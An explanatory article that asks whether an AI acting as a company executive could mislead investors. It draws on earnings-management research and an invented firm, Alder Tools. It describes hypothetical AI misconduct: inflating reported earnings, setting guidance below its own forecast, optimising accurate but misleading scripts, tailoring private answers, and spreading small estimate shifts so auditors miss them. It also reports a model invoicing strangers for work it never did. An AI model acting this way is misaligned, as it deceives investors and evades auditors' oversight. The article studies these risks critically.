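# AI Executives and Investors: Could an AI That Speaks for a Company Manipulate Its Share Price?

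## How companies talk to investors, and what an AI executive would control

A publicly traded company has to tell investors regularly how its business is doing. It publishes accounts, often adds forecasts, and sends its senior managers to explain both to the analysts and fund managers who judge what the shares are worth. The chief executive, chief financial officer and investor relations team normally do this work. An AI executive is an AI system that does the work of a company officer. The relevant part of that work here is deciding or drafting what the company tells investors. Such a system could affect the share price without trading, because the price depends on what investors believe, and much of what they believe comes from the company.

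### Why a share price depends on belief

A share gives its owner a claim on part of the company's future profits. Money that arrives later is worth less today because an investor could earn a return elsewhere in the meantime. If that return is 8% a year, $1.08 due in a year is worth $1 now. A share's present value is the sum of all the payments investors expect from it, each discounted in this way.

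Take a company that pays out all its profit. Investors expect $2 a share next year and growth of 3% in every year after that. The long sum then shrinks to a short formula:

price = next year's payment ÷ (required return − growth) = $2 ÷ (0.08 − 0.03) = $40

If investors come to expect growth of 3.5%, the price rises 11% to $44.44 ($2 ÷ 0.045), although the company has earned no more money and next year's payment is still $2. About 62% of the original $40 came from payments more than ten years away, which nobody can check today.

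The same arithmetic explains why investors care about a cent. An extra cent of profit per share that arrives only once adds about a cent to the value of the share. If investors take it as a sign that every future quarter will bring an extra cent, the yearly payment they expect rises to $2.04 and the price to $40.80. Real investors use more complicated models, in which growth fades and risks change, but their answers depend on the same guesses about the future.

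### Where companies speak

United States companies file an annual report, Form 10-K, with financial statements that an outside auditor has examined. They also file a quarterly report, Form 10-Q, with statements that an auditor has only reviewed. A review is a lighter check in which the auditor mostly asks questions and compares figures.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2026), which regulates United States securities markets, proposed on May 5 to let companies file a half-yearly report instead of quarterly ones. An auditor would review the half-year statements but not audit them, according to the law firm Goodwin's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). Companies that took the option could still publish voluntary earnings announcements for the first and third quarters, according to another law firm's note, Fenwick's *SEC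 Proposal Would Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S*. For those quarters, investors would have the company's own announcement but no filed, reviewed statements to check it against. The change was still a proposal on November 24, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) criticised it for overstating the benefits and understating the harms.

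The earnings release is a press release that usually comes out before or with the full report. It leads with the headline figures, above all earnings per share (EPS), which is profit divided by the number of shares. Managers choose the order, the adjectives and the comparisons, and no auditor approves the wording.

Many companies also publish guidance, a forecast of their own coming results, often given as a range. Analysts publish their own forecasts, and the average or median of these is the consensus forecast. Analysts tend to move their forecasts toward a company's guidance because its managers see orders and costs that analysts cannot.

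On an earnings call, executives read prepared remarks and answer analysts' questions. The company can polish the remarks for weeks, but the answers are live, so analysts and investors listen for hesitation as well as content. A language model could reduce that difference by producing, in seconds, answers as carefully worded as the script.

Between earnings calls, executives meet large shareholders in private. United States rules bar them from sharing important news that isn't public, but a meeting can still shape how an investor interprets public news. A human chief executive has time for only a limited number of these meetings, while an AI system could hold one with every shareholder on the same afternoon. Outsiders would not see any of these conversations.

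### The number, the forecast and the story

Through these channels, an AI executive could influence the profit the company reports, the forecast investors compare it with, and the narrative about what that profit means and what comes next.

The number and the forecast work as a pair, because investors react to the gap between them:

surprise = reported EPS − consensus forecast

A company can produce a positive earnings surprise by raising reported earnings or by keeping the forecast low, and the second requires no change in the accounts. The company's story about its future affects the growth term in the valuation formula, where half a percentage point was worth $4.44 a share. On paper, that story could move the price far more than a one-off cent of profit could. It is also the part of the company's message that investors have most reason to doubt, since they know that managers like to sound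 hopeful and can discount what they hear.

Disclosure is meant to change what investors believe, so doing that is not wrong in itself. Suppose a retailer's total sales rose 8% because it opened new shops, while sales in its older shops fell 2%. A company that wants to inform investors gives both figures and the reason for the rise. A company that wants to persuade them starts with the 8%, dwells on the new shops and mentions the 2% further down. A company that announces that total sales rose 8% on strong demand, and leaves out the older shops, misleads investors even though the 8% is correct.

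One way to tell persuading investors from misleading them is to compare what they believe afterwards with what the speaker believes. Persuasion can bring the two closer together, as when a company that investors have wrongly written off argues its case. A speaker misleads investors by leaving them with a picture that the speaker has good reason to think is wrong. This comparison is harder to make when the speaker is a machine, because a system that scores drafts by their predicted effect on listeners can find the most effective one without forming any view on whether the resulting impression is accurate.

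### How near AI executives are

The Chinese gaming company NetDragon Websoft had already given a virtual executive called Tang Yu the title of rotating CEO, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). A more serious attempt to give an AI executive authority began in July 2026, when the startup Skyfall AI announced that it would buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of it. Skyfall aimed to double the business's revenue in six months. No earlier experiment had gone as far, according to Gil's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (2026). The AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. Humans would keep only legal and regulatory duties, such as signing the purchase documents, setting up the banking and filing taxes (PYMNTS, 2026).

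By November 9 Skyfall had bought three small digital businesses, and its network of AI agents, Steve-001, was running them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reported that a human owner set the direction and approved the most important decisions. Monthly revenue had grown 127.7% at one business, while at another it was still 3% below its level at purchase. The third was too new to assess.

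In a press release issued the same day, Skyfall AI described the weaker result differently, saying that after five years of decline, revenue "has now stabilized" and new customers were arriving. Both accounts can be true, but someone who read only the release would not learn that revenue was lower than when Skyfall bought the business.

The release also describes how the owner keeps control. Before Steve acts, a program checks the type of decision, the spending and the effect on customers. It then lets the action run, lets it run and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. An owner could, for example, allow refunds of up to $30 and hold anything larger. That limit would not catch a sentence in an earnings script, which involves no spending or refund, so an owner would need a separate rule for statements to investors. According to the release, Steve also tried different approaches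 to customer emails, compared the results and rewrote its own instructions to follow the best performers. The same method could be used to optimise what a company tells analysts on an earnings call.

Skyfall's figures come from the company itself and cover a few months. CEO-Bench, which researchers at Princeton University released in June 2026, is a more controlled test. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes how an AI agent runs NovaMind, an invented subscription software company, for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The agent writes code to set prices, buy advertising, fund research, manage capacity and negotiate with business clients. It has to use cancellations and support tickets to infer how satisfied customers are and what they would pay. Costs are due immediately, revenue may take weeks to arrive, and competitors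 keep raising customers' expectations. The run ends early if the balance falls below zero on any day. The score is the cash left at the end.

The researchers revised their results in July, and the revised figures cover sixteen models with three runs each. Only three models finished even their best run with more than the starting $1 million:

| | Cash at end of best run | Runs ending in bankruptcy |
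|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Fixed rules, no AI model | $15.8 million | not reported |

Press coverage often gives higher numbers. The Decoder, for instance, reports $47.15 million for Fable 5, a figure from the first version. In the revised results, a short set of fixed rules beat every model, but the researchers had searched for the best-performing version of those rules, which somewhat exaggerates their advantage. The researchers estimate that the most anyone could earn is very roughly $2.2 billion.

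One part of CEO-Bench is close to guidance. Each simulated week, the agent had to forecast its cash four weeks ahead, and in the early weeks Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than the weakest models. But the forecast didn't count toward the score and no investor acted on it, so an agent had nothing to gain by biasing it. The simulation also leaves out fundraising and compliance, so it measures whether a model can run a business but doesn't show what the model would tell shareholders.

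Newer models still lose money when the customers are real. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that began on November 30, 2026, in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them without human help. All fifteen lost money, and together they made twelve sales, according to the results page, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89, having spent very little and sold nothing. Claude's five businesses made eleven of the twelve sales and lost about $203 each. Ranking by profit over 77 hours favored the model that did least, and anyone who sets a target for an AI executive could have the same problem. Models have done better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where a model runs a vending machine business, GPT-6 Astra finished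 a simulated year with an average of about $15,500.

A looser experiment produced a failure that matters more to investors. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes giving seven models $300 and a computer each and telling them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours none had any revenue. One of them, Qwen 3.8, had sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it had not done, which the company voided. The instruction was crude and the trial short, so this is weak evidence about a supervised system in a large firm, but the model did create sales on paper when it had no real ones.

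AI executives are close enough to matter to investors, because an AI system could be a very good spokesman for a company even if it managed the company poorly. Running a whole company means keeping hundreds of decisions consistent for months. Drafting a call script, or predicting how analysts will react to it, is a much narrower job and closer to what language models already do well. Companies now use them for parts of it.

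### Alder Tools

An invented company makes the possibilities easier to compare. Alder Tools has 100 million shares, and the consensus forecast for the quarter just ended is 50 cents a share. Its profit comes to $49.3 million, or 49.3 cents a share. Rounded to the nearest cent, as companies usually report it, that is 49 cents, one cent short. Alder's AI executive does four things:

- (a) It cuts the warranty reserve, the amount set aside for future repairs under guarantee, by $250,000 before tax. At a 20% tax rate this adds $200,000 to profit, which becomes $49.5 million, or 49.5 cents a share. That rounds to 50.
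- (b) It gives guidance of 50 to 52 cents for next quarter, while its own forecast is 55.
- (c) It writes 1,000 drafts of the call script, all factually accurate, and picks the one that it predicts will raise analysts' forecasts most.
- (d) It answers investors' questions in private chats and tailors each answer to the person asking.

Act (a) changes the company's reported results, (b) changes analysts' forecasts, and (c) and (d) change the story the company tells investors. The acts are better treated as separate cases than as one plan, because (b) keeps analysts' forecasts low while (c) raises them.

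The figures alone are not enough to judge whether (a) is wrong. The smaller reserve may be the better estimate if Alder's tools are breaking less often than before, but it probably is not if the AI executive went looking for $250,000 because it needed another fifth of a cent a share. Act (b) is harder to explain innocently, because the range excludes the AI executive's own best guess. If analysts settle on 51 cents and Alder then earns 55, it will beat the consensus by four cents without any additional sales.

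No sentence in (c) is false, so checking each one against the accounts would reveal no errors. But listeners cannot see the other 999 drafts, some of which would have left analysts less hopeful about the same facts. In (d), investors may each get a different answer. One who cares about dividends may hear mostly about steady cash, while one who wants growth may hear about new products, and they cannot compare answers unless they happen to know each other.

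## Moving reported earnings over a target

In act (a) of the Alder Tools example, the AI executive cut the warranty reserve by $250,000. This added only 0.2 cents a share but moved reported EPS from 49 to 50 cents, so a 0.4% increase in profit appeared as a 2% increase in reported EPS.

Human managers can also use accounting judgment or business decisions each quarter to steer reported profit toward a target, which accountants call earnings management. Much of it stays within the accounting rules, so it is hard to count, and researchers still disagree about how common it is.

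### Changing the estimate or changing the business

Act (a) is accrual-based earnings management. An accrual is an accounting entry that records income or cost before or after the cash moves. Alder sold tools under guarantee this quarter, so it must estimate now what it will spend on repairing them later. Lowering the estimate moves no cash and doesn't make the drills more reliable. If the old estimate was right, the repair bills will exceed the reserve by $250,000, and Alder will report that much less profit before tax in later quarters.

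In real earnings management, the company changes what it does. Alder could cancel $250,000 of advertising and gain the same 0.2 cents. Every figure in its accounts would be correct, but fewer people would hear about its tools. It could also offer discounts so that customers buy in March what they would have bought in April, or make more tools than it can sell. Overproduction raises profit because it spreads the factory's fixed costs over more tools, and the unsold tools' share of those costs stays in inventory until they sell. *Earnings management through real activities manipulation* (Roychowdhury, 2006) found signs of such behavior at companies reporting small annual profits. Further tests in the paper favored earnings management over the innocent explanation that they were responding sensibly to business conditions.

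*Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management* (Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek, 2025) compares the costs with a simple example. A company normally has sales of $100 and expenses of $60, so it earns $40. One year its sales fall to $90, but its managers still want to report $40. They can understate bad debts (money that customers will never pay) by $10, or they can cut $10 of advertising, which reduces the next year's sales by $15.

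| | Profit in the bad year | Profit in the next year | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earnings management | $30 | $40 | $190 |
| Understate bad debts | $40 | $30 | $190 |
| Cut advertising | $40 | $25 | $185 |

The accounting entry only delays the bad news by a year, while the advertising cut permanently loses the company $5 of profit. Managers may still prefer the cut. One finance chief interviewed for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) pointed out that auditors can second-guess an accounting policy but cannot readily challenge an ordinary business decision.

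### What an outsider can measure

An outsider sees Alder's total accruals but not the reasons for them. The usual approach is to predict what accruals a company of its kind would normally have and treat the difference as suspicious. The accounting researcher Jennifer Jones published a model for this in 1991, and Patricia Dechow, Richard Sloan and Amy Sweeney modified it in 1995. The modified Jones model is:

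TA ÷ A = α₁ × (1 ÷ A) + α₂ × (ΔREV − ΔREC) ÷ A + α₃ × (PPE ÷ A) + ε

- TA is the year's total accruals: profit minus the cash that operations brought in.
- A is total assets at the start of the year. Dividing by it makes large and small companies comparable.
- ΔREV is the change in revenue since the previous year.
- ΔREC is the change in receivables, the money that customers owe.
- PPE is the original cost of property, plant and equipment.
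- α₁, α₂ and α₃ are coefficients that researchers estimate by regression, usually across companies in the same industry and year.
- ε is the residual, the part of accruals that the other terms leave unexplained.

Growing companies normally have more unpaid invoices and more stock, so the model allows for revenue growth. It allows for equipment because depreciation, the yearly charge for wear, is a large negative accrual. Subtracting ΔREC is the 1995 modification. A manager can inflate revenue by booking credit sales too early, and Jones's original model would have accepted those sales as normal growth. (Strictly, the 1995 version subtracts ΔREC only when predicting accruals, after estimating the coefficients without it. Many later studies subtract it in both steps.)

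Suppose Alder started the year with assets of $1 billion and equipment that cost $400 million. Revenue grew by $60 million and receivables by $10 million. If α₂ is 0.08, α₃ is −0.05 and the α₁ term is negligible, the model predicts accruals of 0.08 × $50 million − 0.05 × $400 million, or −$16 million. If actual accruals are −$10 million, the residual is $6 million.

Researchers call that residual "discretionary accruals", although it may not result from a manager's discretion. Alder's accruals are $6 million higher than those of peers with similar growth and equipment. The cause could be a new product with longer payment terms, a manager inflating profit, or a model that fits tool makers badly. The residual is more useful for comparing large groups, such as companies about to issue shares and companies that aren't, because some of the chance differences between companies average out. Even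 then, it can mislead if the groups grow at different rates.

It would not expose act (a). In one sample that Gerakos and colleagues use, the standard deviation of accrual expenses between companies was 3.7% of assets. For a company with $1 billion of assets, that is $37 million, about 150 times the cut to Alder's warranty reserve.

### Too few small losses, too few fours

Another approach is to look across many companies for places where results bunch together. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, examined how many companies fell at each level of profit or loss. If nobody cared about zero, tiny losses should be about as common as tiny profits. They found unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits. Changes in earnings showed the same pattern, with unusually few small decreases and unusually many small increases.

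Earnings management would produce that gap, but so could other things. Sales teams that work harder in December to avoid a loss also reduce the number of companies reporting small losses, without deceiving anyone. Tax moves profits closer to zero but may not do the same to losses. A company that earns $1 before tax may keep 80 cents, while one that loses $1 may get no refund that year and report the whole loss. If managers were using accounting entries to turn small losses into profits, their companies should have unusual discretionary accruals, but Gerakos and colleagues note that there is no strong evidence of this.

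Ray Ball, an accounting scholar, went further in 2013 and disputed the general belief that earnings management is widespread. As Gerakos and colleagues recount, he thought the implied amounts were implausibly large. He also found it odd that academics could detect distortions that auditors apparently could not, though auditors have far better information and good reason to look. His point about size is strong, but his point about auditors works better against claims of widespread fraud than against claims that act (a) is widespread, because an auditor may notice a lower warranty estimate and accept it as reasonable.

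Harder work and tax can't easily explain a pattern in the tenths of a cent of earnings per share (EPS). *Quadrophobia* (Grundfest and Malenko, 2009) calculated EPS to one more decimal place than companies report. Managers have most reason to avoid a 4 in that place, since another tenth of a cent would round EPS up to the next cent. The data covered 22,460 companies from 1980 to 2006, according to The Stanford Daily. Each digit should appear about 10% of the time, but 4 appeared only 8.5% of the time in nearly 489,000 quarterly results, a shortfall of roughly 7,300, as reported in Crossing Wall Street's *Wall Street Loves to Round Up*. The digits 2 and 3 were also too rare, and Alder's move from 49.3 to 49.5 cents would fit this pattern by replacing a 3 with a 5.

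Losses provide a check, because a company that loses 3.4 cents a share reports a loss of 3 cents and one that loses 3.5 reports a loss of 4. Managers who round strategically should therefore prefer a low tenths digit when their company makes a loss. The *Online Appendix for “Quadrophobia”* reports that digits 1 to 4 are indeed too common among losses and digits 5 to 9 too rare. It also links the shortage of fours among profits to working-capital accruals, meaning short-term items such as unpaid bills and inventory. It reports no link to real earnings management, which makes sense, because by the time a company knows its EPS to a tenth of a cent, the quarter is over and only the accounting entries can still change.

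None of this proves that a particular entry was wrong. A finance team that arrives at 49.4 cents a share may search for an overlooked gain and find a real one, while a team that arrives at 49.6 doesn't search. Each correction is then proper, but the choice of when to search is biased. Grundfest and Malenko accept that the rounding may result from proper accounting, but they found that companies with a history of missing fours were more likely to later restate their earnings, face SEC enforcement, and be sued by shareholders. The SEC has since brought cases over such rounding. *Quadrophobia* (2022), the version later published in a journal, adds that the pattern is stronger when executives' pay depends more on the share price and when rounding up lets a company meet analysts' forecasts.

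### What finance chiefs say they would do

Statistics on published earnings can't reveal motives, so Graham and colleagues asked the people who prepare them. They collected answers from finance executives at 401 companies, part of them on paper at a New York conference in November 2003. One question described a company that looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter, and asked what it might do within the accounting rules:

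| Possible action | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Cut research, advertising, maintenance or similar spending | 79.9% | 11.2% |
| Delay a project, at a small sacrifice in value | 55.3% | 23.5% |
| Book revenue this quarter, if either quarter is justified | 40.4% | 38.1% |
| Draw on reserves set aside earlier | 27.9% | 50.5% |
| Alter accounting assumptions | 7.9% | 78.2% |

In another question, the executives imagined a project that would return 16% a year when the company's capital cost 12%, so it was worth doing. When the project would leave EPS exactly at the consensus forecast, they gave an average probability of 80% that their company would go ahead. When it would push EPS ten cents below the forecast, the average fell to 59%, and the share who were certain their company would proceed fell from 45% to 18%.

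The executives explained that a miss frightens investors far more than the few missing cents would justify. Investors assume that a healthy company can find a penny somewhere, so a miss suggests hidden trouble. One executive compared it to seeing a cockroach and assuming that hundreds more are behind the walls. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006), in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, concluded that companies destroy more value chasing earnings targets than investors lost in the high-profile frauds of the time. The comparison with fraud relies on what executives say they would do.

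The timing may also have affected the answers. Enron and WorldCom had recently collapsed in accounting scandals, so an executive in 2003 might have admitted to cutting advertising more readily than to changing an estimate. *Earnings Quality* (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2013) reduced that problem by asking finance chiefs about companies in general. The 169 from public companies estimated that in any given period about 20% of companies misrepresent their performance within the accounting rules, typically by about 10% of EPS. They thought 60% of this misrepresentation raised earnings and 40% lowered them, often to save profit for later. Only 5.4% of the executives invited had responded, and they were giving opinions about other companies' books. Still, 10% of Alder's EPS would be about five cents, 25 times as much as act (a).

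### Following the money into the next year

Gerakos and colleagues tried to tell the two methods apart by looking at what happens afterwards, because managed earnings have to reverse. The reversal should show up in later accruals if managers used accruals, and mainly in later cash flows if they cut useful spending.

For annual results, the study compared 3,268 cases in which profit rose slightly without sales growth with 19,597 in which profit rose slightly and sales grew. For each extra dollar of current profit, the following year's change in profit was about 14 cents lower in the group without sales growth. The difference came from both cash and accruals, consistent with companies using both methods. However, companies without sales growth may have less durable profits even if they use neither method.

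Their quarterly test is closer to Alder's situation. It compares companies that met the consensus forecast or beat it by a cent in the fourth quarter with companies that missed by one or two cents. Profits were again less lasting at the companies that met or beat the forecast, by about 9 cents on the dollar, but this time accruals alone explained the difference. The researchers suggest this is because managers have little time to change operations in the last weeks of a quarter.

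This fits the missing fours but not the survey, in which executives facing a shortfall near the end of a quarter mostly chose to cut spending. The evidence from actual earnings deserves more weight, because executives had reasons to understate how much they use accounting to meet targets. An accounting entry is the obvious way to close a gap of a fraction of a cent discovered after the quarter has closed.

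### Why managers inflate profits that investors already discount

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed why earnings management might persist even when investors expect it and allow for it, which would seem to make it pointless. He was considering managers' real business decisions, such as skimping on customer service.

In his model, a company's natural profit has a permanent part, which drifts over time, and a temporary part, which is noise. Nobody can observe the two separately. The manager can also "borrow" an amount b from next year's profit by giving up a good investment that outsiders cannot see:

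reported profit = natural profit + b − c(last year's b)

Here c(b) is what the company loses next year. The first dollar borrowed costs 1 + r, where r is the return investors require. Each further dollar costs more because the manager has to give up better and better investments.

Investors expect some borrowing, so they correct reported profit for the amount they expect. They then use the corrected figure to update their forecast of every future year. The weight they put on the latest profit is α₀:

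α₀ = √(k²/4 + k) − k/2

where k is the variance of permanent changes divided by the variance of the noise. With k = 0.05, α₀ is 0.2, so an unexpected extra dollar of profit today raises the forecast for every future year by 20 cents. At r = 8%, that raises the company's value by 0.2 ÷ 0.08 = $2.50.

The manager will sell a fraction π of their shares at today's price and keep the rest. Another dollar of borrowing brings $1 of profit now and lifts the price by α₀ ÷ r, but costs the company c′(b) next year, where c′(b) is the cost of the last dollar borrowed. The manager feels only the fraction 1 − π of that cost, and stops when gain and cost are equal:

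c′(b) = [(1 + r) ÷ (1 − π)] × [1 + πα₀ ÷ r]

A manager who will sell no shares has π = 0, so c′(b) is 1 + r and the manager borrows nothing. With π = 10%, the right-hand side is 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5. The manager keeps borrowing until the last dollar of profit today costs $1.50 next year.

Suppose that borrowing b million dollars costs 1.08b + 0.021b² million dollars next year. When the company borrows $10 million, the last dollar costs $1.50 and the total cost is $12.9 million. Each year the company borrows $10 million and repays $12.9 million, so it reports $2.9 million less than its natural profit. Investors know this and add the $2.9 million back. Their estimate of natural profit is right on average, so the company loses $2.9 million a year and gains nothing from the borrowing.

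If one manager stops borrowing, the company still repays $12.9 million this year but borrows nothing. Investors add back the usual $2.9 million and conclude that natural profit has fallen by $10 million. They lower their forecasts by $2 million a year and their valuation of the company by $25 million. Stein compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, because managers and investors would all be better off without the borrowing, but each manager would gain by borrowing if investors trusted managers not to.

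*The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) offers a less bleak variant. In its model, managers know whether a bad shock will pass, and those who expect it to pass cut investment to raise earnings and signal strength. The strongest companies don't need to do this. The cuts still cost companies money, but investors can learn something from them.

Real investors may not make the right correction on average, as the investors in Stein's model do. According to *Quadrophobia*, they seem not to see through strategic rounding. *The Fourth-Quarter Earnings Effect* documents a much larger pattern that neither analysts nor investors fully allow for. Average fourth-quarter earnings are 47.4% lower than those of the first three quarters. INSEAD Knowledge attributes the dip largely to managers underestimating costs earlier in the year. Some of those estimates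 may be careless rather than strategic, but a recurring pattern of that size should be easier to anticipate than rounding of a fifth of a cent.

### If an AI executive is better at it than investors assume

Investors base their correction on what human managers can do. One finance chief told Graham and colleagues that real earnings management takes more work than making accounting choices, because it requires knowing the company's operations thoroughly. An AI executive with access to every order, contract and maintenance schedule could find the cuts that do the least damage, perhaps in the last week of a quarter. That would weaken the practical limit that Gerakos and colleagues suggest for human managers.

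In the example above, suppose better choices lower the cost of borrowing to 1.08b + 0.015b². The AI executive now borrows $14 million, at which point the last dollar costs $1.50. Investors still expect $10 million, so in the first year they overestimate natural profit by $4 million and the company's value by $10 million. But from the second year the company repays $18.1 million and borrows $14 million, so reported profit is $4.1 million below its natural level. Investors add back only $2.9 million and begin to underestimate each new year's profit. To keep them too optimistic, the AI executive would have to borrow more every year. An AI executive that is better than investors assume therefore makes a temporary gain, which is most valuable to somebody who plans to sell shares soon.

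Once investors realize this, they would expect more borrowing from future earnings, perhaps from every company with an AI executive. If one of those companies then stopped borrowing, it would look worse than it is that year, just as the honest manager did.

The target that owners give the system could matter more than its skill. An AI executive has no shares to sell, so π becomes the weight its target puts on today's share price. With π at 50%, the formula implies that the system would give up $4.86 of next year's profit for one more dollar today. With π at zero, it would not borrow from next year's profit at all. After a switch to zero, the company would have one poor year while it repaid the last borrowing, and profit would be higher afterwards. Owners could publish the target, unlike a human manager's motives, but investors would still need evidence that the system followed it.

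Earnings management through accruals has no such natural limit, because an entry that later reverses destroys little value. Auditors and accounting rules have to supply one. *Financial Reporting Regulation in the Laboratory* describes an experiment in which tight limits on earnings management and the possibility of an audit made earnings reports more informative, while a weak limit made them less informative. A rule that each estimate must be reasonable could be a weak limit for an AI executive. Instead of cutting the warranty reserve by $250,000, Alder's AI executive could shift forty estimates by $6,250 each and keep every one within a reasonable range.

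Statistical tests would not help much either. The system could leave a few fours in place, and if many companies in an industry used it, the Jones model would compare each company's accruals with a norm that was itself inflated. An auditor could more easily catch the search itself if Alder keeps complete logs of what its AI executive did. The auditor could then see that the AI first calculated the $200,000 it needed after tax and only then reconsidered how often the tools break.

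## Setting forecasts that can be beaten

To raise reported EPS by a cent, a company has to earn more or adjust its accounts. It can produce the same earnings surprise by lowering analysts' forecasts by a cent, which takes only a cautious sentence about the coming quarter. In act (b), Alder Tools does this by guiding analysts toward 51 cents a share when it expects to earn 55.

In theory, Alder should gain nothing from publishing low guidance. Its share price should fall when the guidance comes out and recover when the company reports 55 cents, leaving shareholders where accurate guidance would have left them. Researchers have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether this happens in practice.

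### How forecasts come down

Bartov, Givoly and Hayn (1999), in *The Rewards to Meeting or Beating Earnings Expectations*, collected 76,265 quarterly results from 1983 to 1997. For each result they took an early forecast, made just after the previous quarter's results, and a late one, made at least three days before the new results. The two were about 47 days apart on average. They then split the early forecast's error into two parts:

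actual EPS − early forecast = (late forecast − early forecast) + (actual EPS − late forecast)

The first bracket is the revision and the second is the surprise. Suppose an analyst first forecasts 55 cents, then cuts the forecast to 51, and the company reports 53. The company has fallen two cents short of the original forecast but beaten the revised one by two cents.

If revisions only reflected news, they should turn would-be misses into beats about as often as they turn would-be beats into misses. They did not, and the imbalance grew:

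| | 1983–1993 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Results that missed the late forecast | about 48% | 31% |
| Results below the early forecast that still ended as a positive surprise | 29.9% | 44.6% |
| Results at or above the early forecast that still ended as a miss | 19.5% | 12.4% |

Some forecasts would start high and come down without any plan by the company, because analysts who want good relations with it tend to be optimistic about distant quarters and to follow its managers closely on the nearest one. Dawn Matsumoto (2002), in *Management's Incentives to Avoid Negative Earnings Surprises*, tried to separate this effect from deliberate guidance by managers. She used a company's recent earnings and share returns to predict what analysts would forecast, and treated a lower actual forecast as a sign of guidance. She concluded that companies avoid misses both by guiding forecasts down and by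 managing earnings up.

*The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) found that forecasts came down to a beatable level most clearly when the company or its insiders sold shares after the announcement. Those about to sell, such as a company issuing new shares or a manager cashing in stock options, benefit most from good news on results day. The link to managers' own sales is less certain than the pattern itself. Companies that just meet the forecast do show more downward guidance than companies that just miss it, but another test found no more of it when their managers were selling.

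A company buying back its own shares benefits instead from a low price. Teoh, Chang and Zhang (2009) therefore also studied companies' incentives to guide forecasts up and then miss them on purpose. They cite evidence that companies use guidance more widely than earnings management to meet forecasts. An AI executive with a target tied to the share price could guide forecasts down before the company issued shares and up before it bought them back.

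### What beating the forecast is worth

To measure the reward, Bartov and colleagues compared companies whose early forecasts had been wrong by similar amounts. They calculated each share's abnormal return, which is its return beyond what the market's movement would predict. They measured it from just before the early forecast until the day after the results, a period that includes any fall in the price when analysts lowered their forecasts.

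| Result compared with the early forecast | Company beat the late forecast | Company missed the late forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Above | +7.3% | +2.8% |
| Equal | +1.0% | −0.3% |
| Below | −2.8% | −4.7% |

Across all the groups, shares of companies that beat the forecast at the end of the quarter returned almost 3 percentage points more than shares of companies that missed it. An earnings surprise moved the price about twice as much as a forecast revision of the same size. The regression coefficients were 1.54 for surprises and 0.73 for revisions, so lowering the forecast by four cents would reduce the share price by about 2.9 cents, and beating the lowered forecast by four cents would raise it by about 6.2 cents.

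That net gain of 3.2 cents is tiny. Another regression in the paper suggests that most of the reward comes from not missing the forecast. Meeting it went with an extra return of about 1.6%, whatever the size of the surprise. If Alder's shares cost $40, that is 64 cents per share.

The reward was only slightly smaller when the beat seemed to come from lowered forecasts or managed earnings. It was larger for "habitual beaters", which met or beat the forecast in at least 75% of quarters. The researchers found no later reversal of the extra return, even after three years, which suggests that investors were not just being naive. Companies that beat forecasts also went on to do better. Among those whose results exceeded the early forecast, sales grew 23.0% the next year at companies that beat the late forecast and 16.5% at those that missed it. Much of the reward may therefore be a reasonable response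 to information about a company's future, and a company could not create that information just by giving low guidance.

Downing and Sharpe (2003) used a method they describe as more general and found that the timing of earnings news had no benefit for share returns. In many cases, companies that pushed forecasts down to create a positive surprise harmed themselves. This disagreement matters for act (b). If Downing and Sharpe are right, low guidance does not help Alder's shareholders over the quarter as a whole, though it could still help someone who plans to sell just after the results.

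Skinner and Sloan (2002), in *Earnings Surprises, Growth Expectations, and Stock Returns*, found that growth stocks, whose prices assume fast growth, fall disproportionately when earnings miss forecasts. They examined more than 100,000 earnings surprises. According to O'Reilly's *Growth Expectations and the Torpedo Effect*, they measured returns from 12 days before the end of the quarter until the day after the results. Starting early let them include most of the warnings companies give before a bad announcement.

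The valuation formula gives one reason to expect such falls. If a company will pay a dividend of $2 a share next year and investors require an 8% return, lowering expected growth from 3% to 2.5% cuts the price from $40 to $36.36, or 9%. The same half-point reduction from 6% to 5.5% cuts the price from $100 to $80, or 20%. It is less clear that a narrow miss carries an extra penalty. Later work that allowed for the size of the surprise and other differences between companies found little sign of one among either fast-growing or slow-growing companies.

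### Whether investors see through it

Companies also use guidance honestly. A company that warns of a weak quarter gives investors information they need, but a researcher who looks only at forecasts may see the same downward revision that act (b) would produce. Even guidance slightly below the company's best guess may reflect sensible caution, though act (b) goes well beyond that.

Investors can also learn to be more skeptical of companies that beat forecasts. *Meeting or Beating Analyst Expectations*, a 2008 paper by Koh, Matsumoto and Rajgopal, compared the years before and after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Afterwards, the stock market no longer rewarded companies for meeting or just beating forecasts, and it gave a smaller reward for beating them by more. Managers relied less on accruals that raise income and more on guidance. But meeting or beating a forecast had become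 a better sign of future performance, so the researchers thought investors might be too suspicious.

This is the best evidence that low guidance can lose its value, but it comes from a time when investors had just read about Enron, so it does not settle how much they discount low guidance today. Investors also can't easily adjust for a company's bias if the company changes how it sets guidance.

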